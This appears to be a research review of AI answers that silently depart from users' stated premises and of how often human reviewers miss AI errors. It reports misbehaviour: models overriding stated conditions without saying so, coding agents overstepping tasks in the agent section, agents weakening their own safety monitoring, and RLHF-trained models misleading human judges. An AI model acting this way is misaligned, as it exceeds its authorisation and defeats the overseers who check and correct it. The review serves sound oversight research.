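# Showing the premises behind an AI's answer so that reviewers can catch errors

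## What is an off-premise answer, and how could an AI reveal one?

Premise disclosure means having an AI system show the facts and conditions its answer depends on, so that a person can check them before relying on the answer. It mainly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model's reply can contain sound reasoning and still solve a different problem from the one the user posed, because the model changed a fact, added one, or corrected an apparent mistake without saying so. Researchers have studied parts of this problem under other names, such as hallucination, instruction following and human oversight. Few have studied the whole process, from the model's choice of premise to a person's rejection of the answer.

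A *premise* is a fact or condition that an answer takes as given. A *stated premise* is one that the user wrote in the request, and an *assumption* is one that the model added because the request left something open. Nearly every answer has some assumptions. A *deviation* is a point where the answer relies on something that conflicts with a stated premise. An *off-premise answer* contains a deviation or rests on an assumption that the user would reject. *Premise fidelity* is the degree to which an answer rests on the stated premises and on nothing that conflicts with them.

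### A loan at simple interest

Suppose a user asks what a borrower owes after three years on 10,000 euros at 6% simple interest. Under simple interest the lender charges interest on the original sum only, so each year adds 600 euros:

10,000 × (1 + 3 × 0.06) = 11,800 euros

Under compound interest, each year's interest joins the debt and then bears interest itself. The yearly charge climbs from 600 to 636 to 674.16 euros:

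10,000 × 1.06³ = 11,910.16 euros

A model that compounds the interest without saying so outputs 11,910.16 euros. Its arithmetic is correct, but the figure is 110.16 euros too high because the model did not apply a condition the user had stated.

The request also doesn't say whether the 6% applies per year or whether the borrower has repaid anything so far. A model has to assume something on both points, and most users would accept the obvious guesses. But if this borrower paid back 2,000 euros after the first year and the user forgot to mention it, then 11,800 is off-premise too. Only the user could know that, because the answer conflicts with nothing in the request.

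Two other kinds of error look superficially similar. If the model multiplies 3 by 600, gets 1,900 and prints 11,900, it has made a calculation error, which anyone with a calculator can find. If it prints 11,800 and adds that euro banknotes entered circulation in 1999, it has made a factual error, which anyone can find in a reference book (the year was 2002). Neither a calculator nor a reference book exposes the compounding, because finding it requires comparing the answer with the request.

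Research on hallucination makes a similar distinction. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, separates factuality hallucination, where the text conflicts with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, where it conflicts with the instructions, the examples in the prompt or the model's own earlier text. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucination, uses finer categories and separates contradictions of the input from logical errors within the answer. The silent compounding is a contradiction of the input. The forgotten repayment fits that category less well, because a detector that looks only for contradictions would miss it.

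In practice, an off-premise answer can be factually correct. *Distortion Instead of Hallucination* (2026) describes a test in which models had to supply only journal articles. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 broke that condition in 74.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 66.0%. Most of the substitutes were conference papers. For those a model had learned well, it gave the correct bibliographic details, so a fact-checker would have passed the entries.

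A model can also deviate from a premise it has understood. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, altered well-known puzzles and mathematics problems so that the usual solution no longer applied. In one, a pair of rabbits was "permanently infertile", which makes the population constant. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, took the rabbits to be temporarily infertile, and produced the usual Fibonacci growth sequence. In another, models treated an explicit note that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi puzzle as a typo. To distinguish overriding a condition from misunderstanding it, the researchers had a second model check whether the opening paragraphs of the reasoning recognized the altered condition, and scored answers only where they did. The models date from early 2025, so the examples are better evidence of how a deviation arises than of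 how common it is now.

Some deviations are defensible. The user may have typed "simple" while looking at a contract that specifies compounding, and a model that corrects the mistake may produce the number the user needs, but the answer is still off-premise. The user should decide whether to keep the correction, and they can only do that if they know about it.

### Three kinds of disclosure

*Restating* means repeating or marking the user's facts in the answer before or while using them. *Surfacing assumptions* means listing the premises the model added. *Flagging a deviation* means telling the user that the model changed, ignored or doubted a stated premise, and why. The examples below show how each could expose or hide the problem when the model has compounded the interest on the loan.

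| Disclosure | Exposes the compounding | Hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | "10,000 euros, three years, 6% compound interest: 11,910.16 euros." | "10,000 euros, three years, 6% simple interest: 11,910.16 euros." |
| Surfacing assumptions | "I assumed a yearly rate, no repayments, and interest that compounds once a year." | "I assumed a yearly rate and no repayments." |
| Flagging a deviation | "You asked for simple interest. I compounded yearly because many lenders do. Simple interest gives 11,800 euros." | "Lenders calculate interest in different ways, so the exact amount may vary." |

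The failed restatement is probably the most harmful entry in the table, since it puts the right words above the wrong number. There is good evidence that models can do this. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each, then pressed them over several turns to make their proposals more novel or more rigorous. After each of the first five turns, a separate query asked the model to restate the brief. In the last round of these queries, the restatements were 97.3% accurate. Yet under pressure, the share of final proposals that failed at least one hard constraint ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

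Those two percentages come from one AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6; with GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Under the first judge, about nine in ten of the failing runs had only stretched a constraint. But when human raters labelled 486 constraint items, they marked 27 as outright violated where the AI judge marked none, so the breaches are not just the result of a strict AI judge. The bigger limit is that the models restated the constraints in a side conversation that never fed back into the proposal. Kruthof therefore showed that a model able to restate a constraint may still break it, but not whether a restatement inside the answer would keep the model within the constraint or alert a reader.

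A list of assumptions fails less noticeably, by leaving out the assumption that matters. In the loan example, compounding is not strictly an assumption, because the user had already settled the point, so a model that lists it reveals its deviation by accident. In programming, the omitted assumptions can be serious. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption as a choice that the prompt left open, that the code embodies, and that a programmer could have made differently. It gives the example of a login system that stores passwords with MD5, a weak method. The code passes its functional tests, and nothing in the output draws attention to the choice.

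OpenAI already asks its models for such disclosures. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, advises that instead of asking a trivial question, a model can often make an assumption that the user can correct (OpenAI, 2025). If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should answer for Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another Rochester. In a second example, which comes close to flagging, a developer has restricted the model to metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model may answer in kilometres if it mentions the restriction. Giving the same figure without mentioning the restriction is a violation, because it "misleads the user by not mentioning the conflict". The conflict here is between two instructions, whereas in the loan example it is between the user's fact and the model's,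 but in both cases the remedy is to mention the conflict. These rules don't show how often models follow them.

### From disclosure to a caught error

A disclosure prevents nothing by itself. Someone has to use it, and that someone is the *reviewer*, the person who decides whether to accept the answer. Four things must happen in order:

1. The model discloses the premise it used.
2. The reviewer reads the disclosure.
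3. The reviewer compares it with what the user asked for.
4. The reviewer acts on the mismatch, by rejecting or correcting the answer.

Losses multiply along the way. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, given that the earlier ones had, the whole chain would catch 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the off-premise answers. (The 80% is invented, for illustration.)

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose a similar sequence for human oversight of AI in general. For monitoring to succeed, they argue, the relevant information must be available, and overseers must detect it and interpret it correctly. Overseers then need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention must be feasible at the time. The framework is conceptual and draws on several disciplines, so it supports the overall sequence but doesn't measure any of the steps.

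The first step depends partly on where the premise appears. Many current models write a *chain of thought*, step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer. The decision to compound may be stated plainly there and nowhere else, which helps only reviewers who can see it. Some developers hide this text. For example, *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) notes that OpenAI's programming interface does not show GPT-5.5's reasoning.

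Training can also encourage off-premise answers. In *preference training*, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers they preferred. Raters can judge only what they notice, so one who overlooks the compounding and likes the clear figure will reward an off-premise answer. The same rater might well give a lower rating to a version with a note about interest conventions, because the note seems fussy.

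The best evidence on the second and third steps comes from a related problem, a model's attempts to correct its user's factual mistakes. *Pushback in a Haystack* examined replies to users who asked for study material while repeating a false statement. The replies averaged 46.7 lines, two or three of which challenged the statement. In 29.4% of replies, the challenge was mixed with affirmation, which usually came first.

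The same study then showed replies to 300 English, German and Chinese speakers, who rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading. Even after a reply that explicitly refuted the false statement and contained no affirmation, English speakers rated the statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers only 43.8%. Both figures fell below 29% when the wording was indirect. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that affirmed first and then objected indirectly shifted ratings significantly.

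The participants believed they were judging search suggestions, so the experiment measured what people notice while focused on something else. A reviewer whose job is to find errors might do better. The result is still evidence against the vague flag in the loan table, and against a clear flag placed forty lines down.

The difficulty of the comparison depends on the answer's *legibility*, meaning how easily a less capable checker can tell whether the answer is right. A bare "11,910.16" is hard to check. If the answer also shows yearly charges of 600, 636 and 674.16 euros, a reader who knows that simple interest is the same every year can spot the problem, even if the word "compound" never appears.

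A small pilot suggests that people may be able to make the comparison once they can see the AI's assumptions. In *Assumption Harvesting*, Cheng interviewed eight students and early-career professionals before a workshop in Taipei. None described systematically looking for the assumptions behind an AI's answer. When a model then listed its assumptions, they could often pick out the fragile ones. This is weak evidence at best, because the participants were self-selected and there was no control group. Nobody measured whether they went on to reject a wrong answer.

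### Counting misses and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well the chain works. The *miss rate* is the share of wrong answers that reviewers accept. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of right answers that they reject. Take 1,000 loan answers of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong, and two imaginary reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Correct verdicts |
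|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 50 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 100% | 0% | 95.0% |
| Checks the premises | 10 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 20% | 10% | 89.5% |

The first reviewer has the higher overall accuracy despite catching no errors. When most answers are right, they dominate the average, so a study that reports only the share of correct verdicts can make careful review look like a disadvantage. Which reviewer is preferable depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a needless rejection.

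Both the miss rate and the false alarm rate are necessary because either one is easy to improve alone. A warning under every answer could make reviewers more suspicious in general, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task. In signal detection theory, the ability to tell right from wrong is separate from the readiness to object. A useful disclosure improves that ability, so it lowers the miss rate without a matching rise in false alarms.

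Reviewers may also find errors harder to catch when they are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed experiments in which undergraduates sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of those cells on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. Misses fell and false alarms rose as cancerous cells became more common.

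Adding more reviewers did not help in the 10% condition. If each of three independent reviewers is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. For the students' 48.9%, the formula gives 48.4%, and majorities of five and seven also missed more than single students did. Cell images differ greatly from loan calculations, and the students had no disclosures to read. But if the pattern carries over, reviewers of a more accurate model would be more likely to miss each error that remains.

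## How often do models depart from what the user told them?

Nobody appears to have measured how often models depart from their users' facts in everyday use. The published rates come from tests that researchers built to provoke such departures, and they range from zero to more than 90%, depending on the model and the test. These rates help identify the conditions that lead to departures, but they can't be used to predict how many a particular user will see. They also don't measure whether disclosure reaches a reviewer, because the researchers scored the models' answers and actions without asking a person to accept or reject them.

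### Familiar problems with one condition changed

The puzzle about the infertile rabbits comes from ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 problems that Jang and colleagues made by altering well-known ones. For the mathematics half, they took 90 problems from the AIME, an American school competition, and 130 of the hardest in MATH500, a standard test collection. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each problem, adding an unusual condition to each variant. A stronger model, o4-mini, then removed variants that contradicted themselves, had no solution or left the original solution intact. A human annotator checked the rest, leaving 84 of the original 1,100 variants.

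The other 80 problems are versions of ten classic puzzles, with a condition changed or dropped to make the answer easy. One asks how to measure three gallons with a set of jugs that includes a three-gallon jug. The puzzle about "permanently infertile" rabbits is also in this group. The reasoning model got it wrong, but a model that did not write a long chain of thought solved it.

Jang and colleagues sorted the failures into three patterns. In *interpretation overload*, the model considers several readings of a clear condition and switches between them. Changing "permanently" infertile to "temporarily" infertile looks like an example. In *input distrust*, the model treats a condition as a typo or translation error, as with the note about the Tower of Hanoi. In *partial instruction attention*, it follows only some of the instructions, typically the later or more prominent ones. Input distrust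 is probably the easiest for a model to flag because the doubt already appears in its reasoning, while a model that skipped a condition may have nothing to report.

To measure how far a chain of thought slides back towards the usual solution, the researchers defined a *contamination ratio*:

contamination ratio = (1/*n*) × Σ 1[cos(*rᵢ*, *o*) > cos(*rᵢ*, *m*)]

Here *rᵢ* is one of the *n* paragraphs of reasoning, *o* is the solution to the original problem and *m* is the solution to the modified one. Software turns each text into a list of numbers, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The bracket is 1 if the paragraph is closer to the original solution and 0 otherwise. In the rabbit problem, a paragraph that adds up the last two months would count as contaminated, and one noting that no rabbits are born would not. Accuracy held up until about 40% of the paragraphs were contaminated,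 then dropped sharply. In reasoning models, wrong answers also became more contaminated as the reasoning went on.

A second measure, *p-pass@1*, is meant to exclude attempts in which the model misunderstood the problem:

p-pass@1 = Σ (*pₖ* × *cₖ*) / Σ *pₖ*

For attempt *k*, *pₖ* is 1 if the opening of the reasoning reflects the altered conditions, and *cₖ* is 1 if the final answer is correct. If a model's opening reasoning reflects the altered conditions in eight of ten attempts, and two of those eight end in a correct answer, the model scores 25%. The table gives this score for five pairs of models, with the base model first in each cell and its reasoning counterpart second.

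| Base model → reasoning model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning off → on | 46.2 → 24.1 | 55.5 → 27.5 | 74.2 → 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 54.7 → 49.1 | 60.7 → 48.6 | 66.2 → 51.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off → on | 57.8 → 57.0 | 41.5 → 40.4 | 80.0 → 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off → on | 58.6 → 50.5 | 56.6 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 69.4 |
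| ChatGPT-4o → o3-mini | 38.3 → 36.9 | 42.9 → 49.6 | 63.6 → 59.3 |

Reasoning models mostly did worse, but by widely varying amounts. Qwen3-235B did much worse on all three sets, while Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed on two of them and o3-mini beat its partner on MATH500. The margins of error on the mathematics sets are around five to eight points, so several of the smaller gaps could be noise.

Long reasoning doesn't fully explain the problem either. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning early and made it answer, its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 33.3% to 53.7%, but its score on the original problems fell from 75.4% to 31.1%. More reasoning helped o4-mini, whose score on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 39.1% at the lowest effort setting to 53.5% at the highest. The researchers also tried prompts telling the model that the problem had no typing errors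 and that it should follow the instructions as written. With the best of these prompts, Qwen3-32B scored 45.3% on altered AIME, still far below its score on the originals.

There are reasons to treat the exact percentages with caution. A wrong answer to a hard competition problem may be an ordinary calculation error, so the puzzles are better evidence of overriding than the mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini determined the *p* in p-pass@1 by judging whether any part of the first 15 paragraphs resembled the reference solution, which is a fairly loose test of understanding. Some reference solutions are also wrong. One sample problem asks for all *x* other than 1 that satisfy (*x*² + 2*x* + 1)/(*x*² − 1) = 2, and the answer key gives 3 and −1. But −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answers 3 would be marked wrong. *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via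 Latent Spike Steering* (2026) reused only 52 of the 84 mathematics problems and 33 of the 80 puzzles, after removing ambiguous, ill-defined and near-duplicate items.

### Does the problem persist in 2026 models?

All the models in that comparison date from 2025 or earlier, and no one seems to have published ReasoningTrap scores for the leading models of 2026. The closest substitute is *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which collected 30 riddles and removed the trick from each by changing a few words. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, three days later, so a model that still brings up the horse has answered the original riddle instead of the altered one.

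Nine models, among them GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred people did better on the altered riddles, averaging 80.5%, compared with 50.5% on the real ones. Over 90% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The models seem to make these errors partly because they have memorized the real riddles. The researchers gave them the first 40% of each real riddle to continue, and where a model could reproduce the text, it did better on that riddle and worse on its altered version.

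Gemini 3.1 Pro usually took the altered riddles literally, so the failure isn't inevitable. Each of the other eight models kept looking for a trick in more than a third of cases. However, Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine models without extended reasoning, and few people would use them that way on a problem that matters.

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) provides some evidence on reasoning that points the other way from ReasoningTrap. The study changed a single condition in scientific problems so that the standard method no longer applied. Turning on reasoning narrowed the resulting gap in accuracy for every model, though it closed it for none. In the clearest case, seven of nine configurations returned the exact wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from the standard method. Models had most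 trouble judging whether an approximation was still valid, solving 42% of those problems. Models tended to fall back on the familiar solution with or without reasoning, but because reasoning narrowed the gap, it seems unsafe to conclude from ReasoningTrap that reasoning generally makes models more stubborn.

The same tendency can make a model miss a condition that the user left unstated because it seemed obvious. In *BrainBench* (2026), models favoured walking to a nearby destination even when the errand, such as a car wash, required the car. They averaged 40% on such questions.

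### Questions with a fact missing

A model can also go wrong by filling a gap. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, studied problems that lack a fact needed to solve them. Let *P* be the set of premises, *Q* the question and *F*(*P*, *Q*) the set of answers that follow logically. Removing a premise *Pᵢ* leaves a smaller set *P*′, and the result is a *missing-premise problem* if

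|*F*(*P*, *Q*)| = 1 and |*F*(*P*′, *Q*)| ≠ 1

The full problem has exactly one answer, and the reduced problem has none or several. If James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, he runs 540 metres a week. If the problem doesn't give the length of a sprint, any total is possible.

The researchers produced such problems in three ways. They generated 50 formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*). They attached the wrong question to 300 elementary word problems, so that a story about cookies, for example, ended with a question about pencils. And they deleted a necessary condition from 582 school math problems in GSM8K and 58 harder problems in MATH500. A model passed if it identified the gap and either declined to answer or asked for the missing fact.

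The pass rate depended heavily on the kind of gap. DeepSeek R1 passed 84.3% of the mismatched word problems, but only 16.5% of the GSM8K problems, 3.8% of the MATH500 problems and 6.0% of the formulas. GPT-4o passed 46.9% of the GSM8K problems and 15.4% of the MATH500 problems. Most reasoning models did worse than the non-reasoning models, but OpenAI's o1 had the best rate on GSM8K, at 55.7%.

A model may notice the gap and still answer, so the low rates don't mean that the models missed it. A second model read DeepSeek R1's reasoning step by step and found that R1 had suspected the problem was unsolvable in 95.5% of the GSM8K cases, on average by the second step. R1 then went on for thousands of tokens (word fragments) and usually gave an answer anyway. This early suspicion matters for whether the model could be made to point out the gap.

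The pass mark was strict in that a model that wrote "assuming each sprint is 60 metres" and then answered would have failed, even though a reviewer could have caught that assumption. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates five responses: inventing the fact silently, stating an assumption, declining, answering with a formula that leaves the unknown open, and asking. On its 274 problems, a higher score means more of the responses later in that list.

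Their results also suggest where the habit comes from. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by rewarding some of its outputs. When it rewarded only correct answers to complete problems, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 83.7% to 93.9%, but its score on missing-premise problems fell from 22.8 to 8.7. Qwen3-14B's fell from 29.2 to 5.3. That would make sense if every training problem had an answer, because the model would never be rewarded for pointing out a missing premise. The habit can also spread easily between models. After Fan and colleagues trained a small model on just 50 of DeepSeek R1's replies to unsolvable formulas, it became less likely to decline to answer.

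These are small open models, and there appears to be no published rerun of Fan and colleagues' test on the strongest models of 2026. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a related weakness. A model was asked for a total in dollars when the problem contained no price, and it correctly replied that the total could not be determined. When the question included an invented price of $3, the model multiplied by it without comment. Using that price is arguably what the user asked for, but in tests based on a text passage, models sometimes attributed the invented figure to the passage, which would mislead any reviewer who did not check the passage.

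### Agents that act on a guess

An *agent* is a model that carries out a task by running commands and changing files. If it guesses wrongly about something the user didn't specify, it may delete a database, and noting the assumption afterwards would be too late to prevent this.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 tasks from DevOps, the work of building, releasing and running software, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. The researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each task, 2,208 in all. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they named its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect shared systems. The environment and the correct action stayed the same. A program compared the system before and after each run and recorded an *overstep* if the agent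 had touched the wrong object or done more than the task required.

| Agent software and model | Acted | Overstepped, of all runs | Overstepped, of runs with an action | Asked the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
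| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

Ji and colleagues report in their abstract that agents committed violations in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. DeepSeek-v4 overstepped most often overall because it nearly always acted. When they did act, most agents overstepped at similar rates.

Agents acted on the wrong object mostly because the target was described vaguely. When the instruction named a unique object, agents that acted touched a wrong one in 9.6% of cases. When a phrase like "the old one" matched several objects, they did so in 75.1%. Agents asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but not nearly enough to prevent the added errors. They were almost as likely to act when the possible harm was high (64.0% of runs) as when it was low (65.5%).

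In most of these oversteps, the instruction left the point open and the agent acted on an assumption the user would reject, rather than deviating from the instruction. The agents also never had to ask for permission before running a command, a safeguard that many users keep. The test used smaller or cheaper models, so stronger ones may do better.

Telling an agent what it is authorized to do can greatly reduce how often it goes beyond its task. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt included such a statement. Claude Code never went beyond the task when the statement was included, but did so in 17.1% of cases when it was left out. Qu and colleagues warn that agents may be matching the statement's wording instead of working out the boundary, in which case the 0% would overstate how well they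 recognize limits. *SNARE* (2026), which searched for scenarios that would provoke unauthorized actions, found them in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

### Mistakes that later work builds on

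In a longer project, the answer to one request becomes a premise of the next. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested ten models on 280 chains of 20 programming requests, drawn from the histories of 140 real projects. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so this is the most current evidence on the question. Each request started a new conversation, which continued from the code left by the previous one. Hidden tests checked the work after every request, but the agent never received the results.

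On average the agents completed 95% of requests taken singly and 51% of the chains. That contrast is less telling than it looks. If each request failed independently 5% of the time, only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of chains would get through without an error. The measured share without any error along the way was 39%, close to that figure. (The 51% is higher because it includes chains in which the agent repaired its mistakes by the end.)

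The better evidence that mistakes spread comes from giving agents the same request with different starting code. Requests that followed an undetected mistake failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agent started from the developers' correct code instead. Agents did only about one point worse on their own code than on human code when their code had passed the tests, so who wrote it hardly mattered. Agents seldom repaired the damage later, and only 14–33% of the tests that failed, depending on the model, ever passed again.

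An agent can fail a test without departing from what the user told it. The most common cause of failure was the agent breaking something the request hadn't touched. Leaving out part of the specification, another frequent cause, is closer to a departure from the user's facts. Hidden tests can also miss unstated assumptions, as with the weakly protected passwords in Wu's example. Whatever the first mistake was, the next request rests on the assumption that the existing code works, and neither the agent nor the user has any sign that it doesn't.

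Review by another model did not solve the problem. Cuadron and Gupta asked all ten models to judge finished code, half of it wrong, and they were right 53% of the time. The lenient models accepted 77–95% of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct code. External feedback was more useful. Telling the models only that verification had failed, then giving them one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. In a separate experiment with two of the models, naming the failing tests once helped about as much as repeating the bare message for three rounds.

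## How often do reviewers accept wrong answers?

In experiments where people reviewed AI output without special help, they accepted between about 30% and 80% of the wrong answers. The reviewers ranged from radiologists to members of the public, and the AI's errors were of many kinds, not just departures from what a user had said. The experiments cover the steps from reading an answer to acting on it. The models did not deliberately disclose their premises, so the results are a baseline for judging whether disclosure helps.

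### Physicians

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the study that most resembled ordinary work. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, which the physicians could edit before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, and only one physician dealt with all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

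The four drafts contained a typo in a medication's name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to notice signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the physicians missed each error and 35–45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. So for each error, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the mistake in. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance. The study measured the correction of errors and the physicians' opinions, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

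Experience seems to protect reviewers only partly from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists sort mammograms into standard diagnostic categories. The radiologists saw simulated suggestions presented as the output of a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were categories rather than written answers, so the AI's wording can't explain the result.

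Reviewers may also leave more errors in an AI's draft than in a colleague's. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, resident physicians made over 20% fewer edits to hospital stay summaries drafted by the AI than to those drafted by physicians. Senior physicians then judged that the edited AI drafts contained somewhat more invented details, though mostly minor ones.

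### Programmers

An *assertion* is a line of code that raises an error if a condition doesn't hold, for example if a function returns an unsorted list. Some researchers hope that programmers can check a few AI-written assertions instead of reading all the code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether 86 Python programmers could tell correct assertions from wrong ones. Each programmer judged ten assertions, half of them wrong, against a function and a short description of what it should do. They accepted 51.0% of the wrong assertions and rejected 26.1% of the correct ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether or not they were right.

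The hardest error to spot was in an assertion about a function that returns the unique elements two lists have in common. Ninety percent of the programmers who saw the assertion accepted it. Given [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1]. The assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it checked for [1, 1] and would have raised an error on a correct result.

A low miss rate doesn't always mean that reviewers can recognize errors. For another function, programmers rejected the wrong assertion 82% of the time, but they rejected the correct one just as often. They were evidently suspicious of both and couldn't tell them apart.

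Four fifths of the items also had a comment explaining the assertion, so the study did not test only unaided review. But the comments made no overall difference to accuracy.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found a lower miss rate among ten students with Python experience. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. They accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs from a small model. The researchers then trained that model on a reward that imitated human ratings, and the students' miss rate rose to 47.9%. Both figures cover only problems that the model got wrong before and after training, so a change in which problems it failed can't explain the rise.

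### Readers without specialist knowledge

Wen and colleagues ran the same comparison with 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, while a model argued for one of them. Training the model on one reward raised the share of wrong answers the readers accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. Training it on another reward, based on public ratings of chatbots, raised that share from 46.7% to 70.2%.

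In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked members of the American public to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. They measured how well these estimates separated right answers from wrong ones using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions, so they contained useful information about the answers' reliability that readers didn't get.

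The study reports no miss rate, but its multiple-choice results allow a rough estimate. Participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they departed from it in 18% of responses. In those cases the model was right 39% of the time and wrong 61%. Overall it was right about half the time, so:

- share of wrong answers overruled: (0.18 × 0.61) / 0.5 ≈ 22%, a miss rate of about 78%
- share of right answers overruled: (0.18 × 0.39) / 0.5 ≈ 14%, the false-alarm rate

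The estimate pools responses to ordinary explanations with responses to explanations that the researchers had reworded.

People also follow wrong advice on puzzles that need no specialist knowledge. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that invite a quick but wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, those who opened the chat in the first experiment followed its advice more than 90% of the time when it was right and about 80% when it was wrong. Accuracy was about 31% when the advice was faulty, compared with 46% for people who worked without the chatbot.

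The table compares these rates. Dashes mark missing figures, and arrows show the change after training on human ratings or imitations of them.

| Study and reviewers | Material | Wrong items | Time per item | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians | Replies to patients | 4 of 18 | – | about 67% | – |
| Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists | Mammogram categories | 12 of 40 | – | at most 55–80%, by experience | 18–20% |
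| Kaufman and Murali, 86 programmers | Assertions | half | about 2 minutes used | 51% | 26% |
| Wen and colleagues, 10 students | Programs | – | 10 minutes | 30% → 48% | – |
| Wen and colleagues, 35 readers | Answers about a passage | – | 3 minutes | 41% → 65%; 47% → 70% | – |
| Steyvers and colleagues, general public | Exam questions | about half | – | about 78% (estimate) | about 14% (estimate) |
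| Shaw and Nave, chatbot users | Short puzzles | – | – | about 80% | under 10% |

The rates can't be used to rank the professions, because the tasks differed in difficulty and the researchers chose how many errors to include. The radiologists' miss rates are upper limits on how often they accepted wrong suggestions, since a radiologist could have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category. Where both rates are available, reviewers accepted wrong items far more often than they rejected right ones.

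### Why reviewers miss errors

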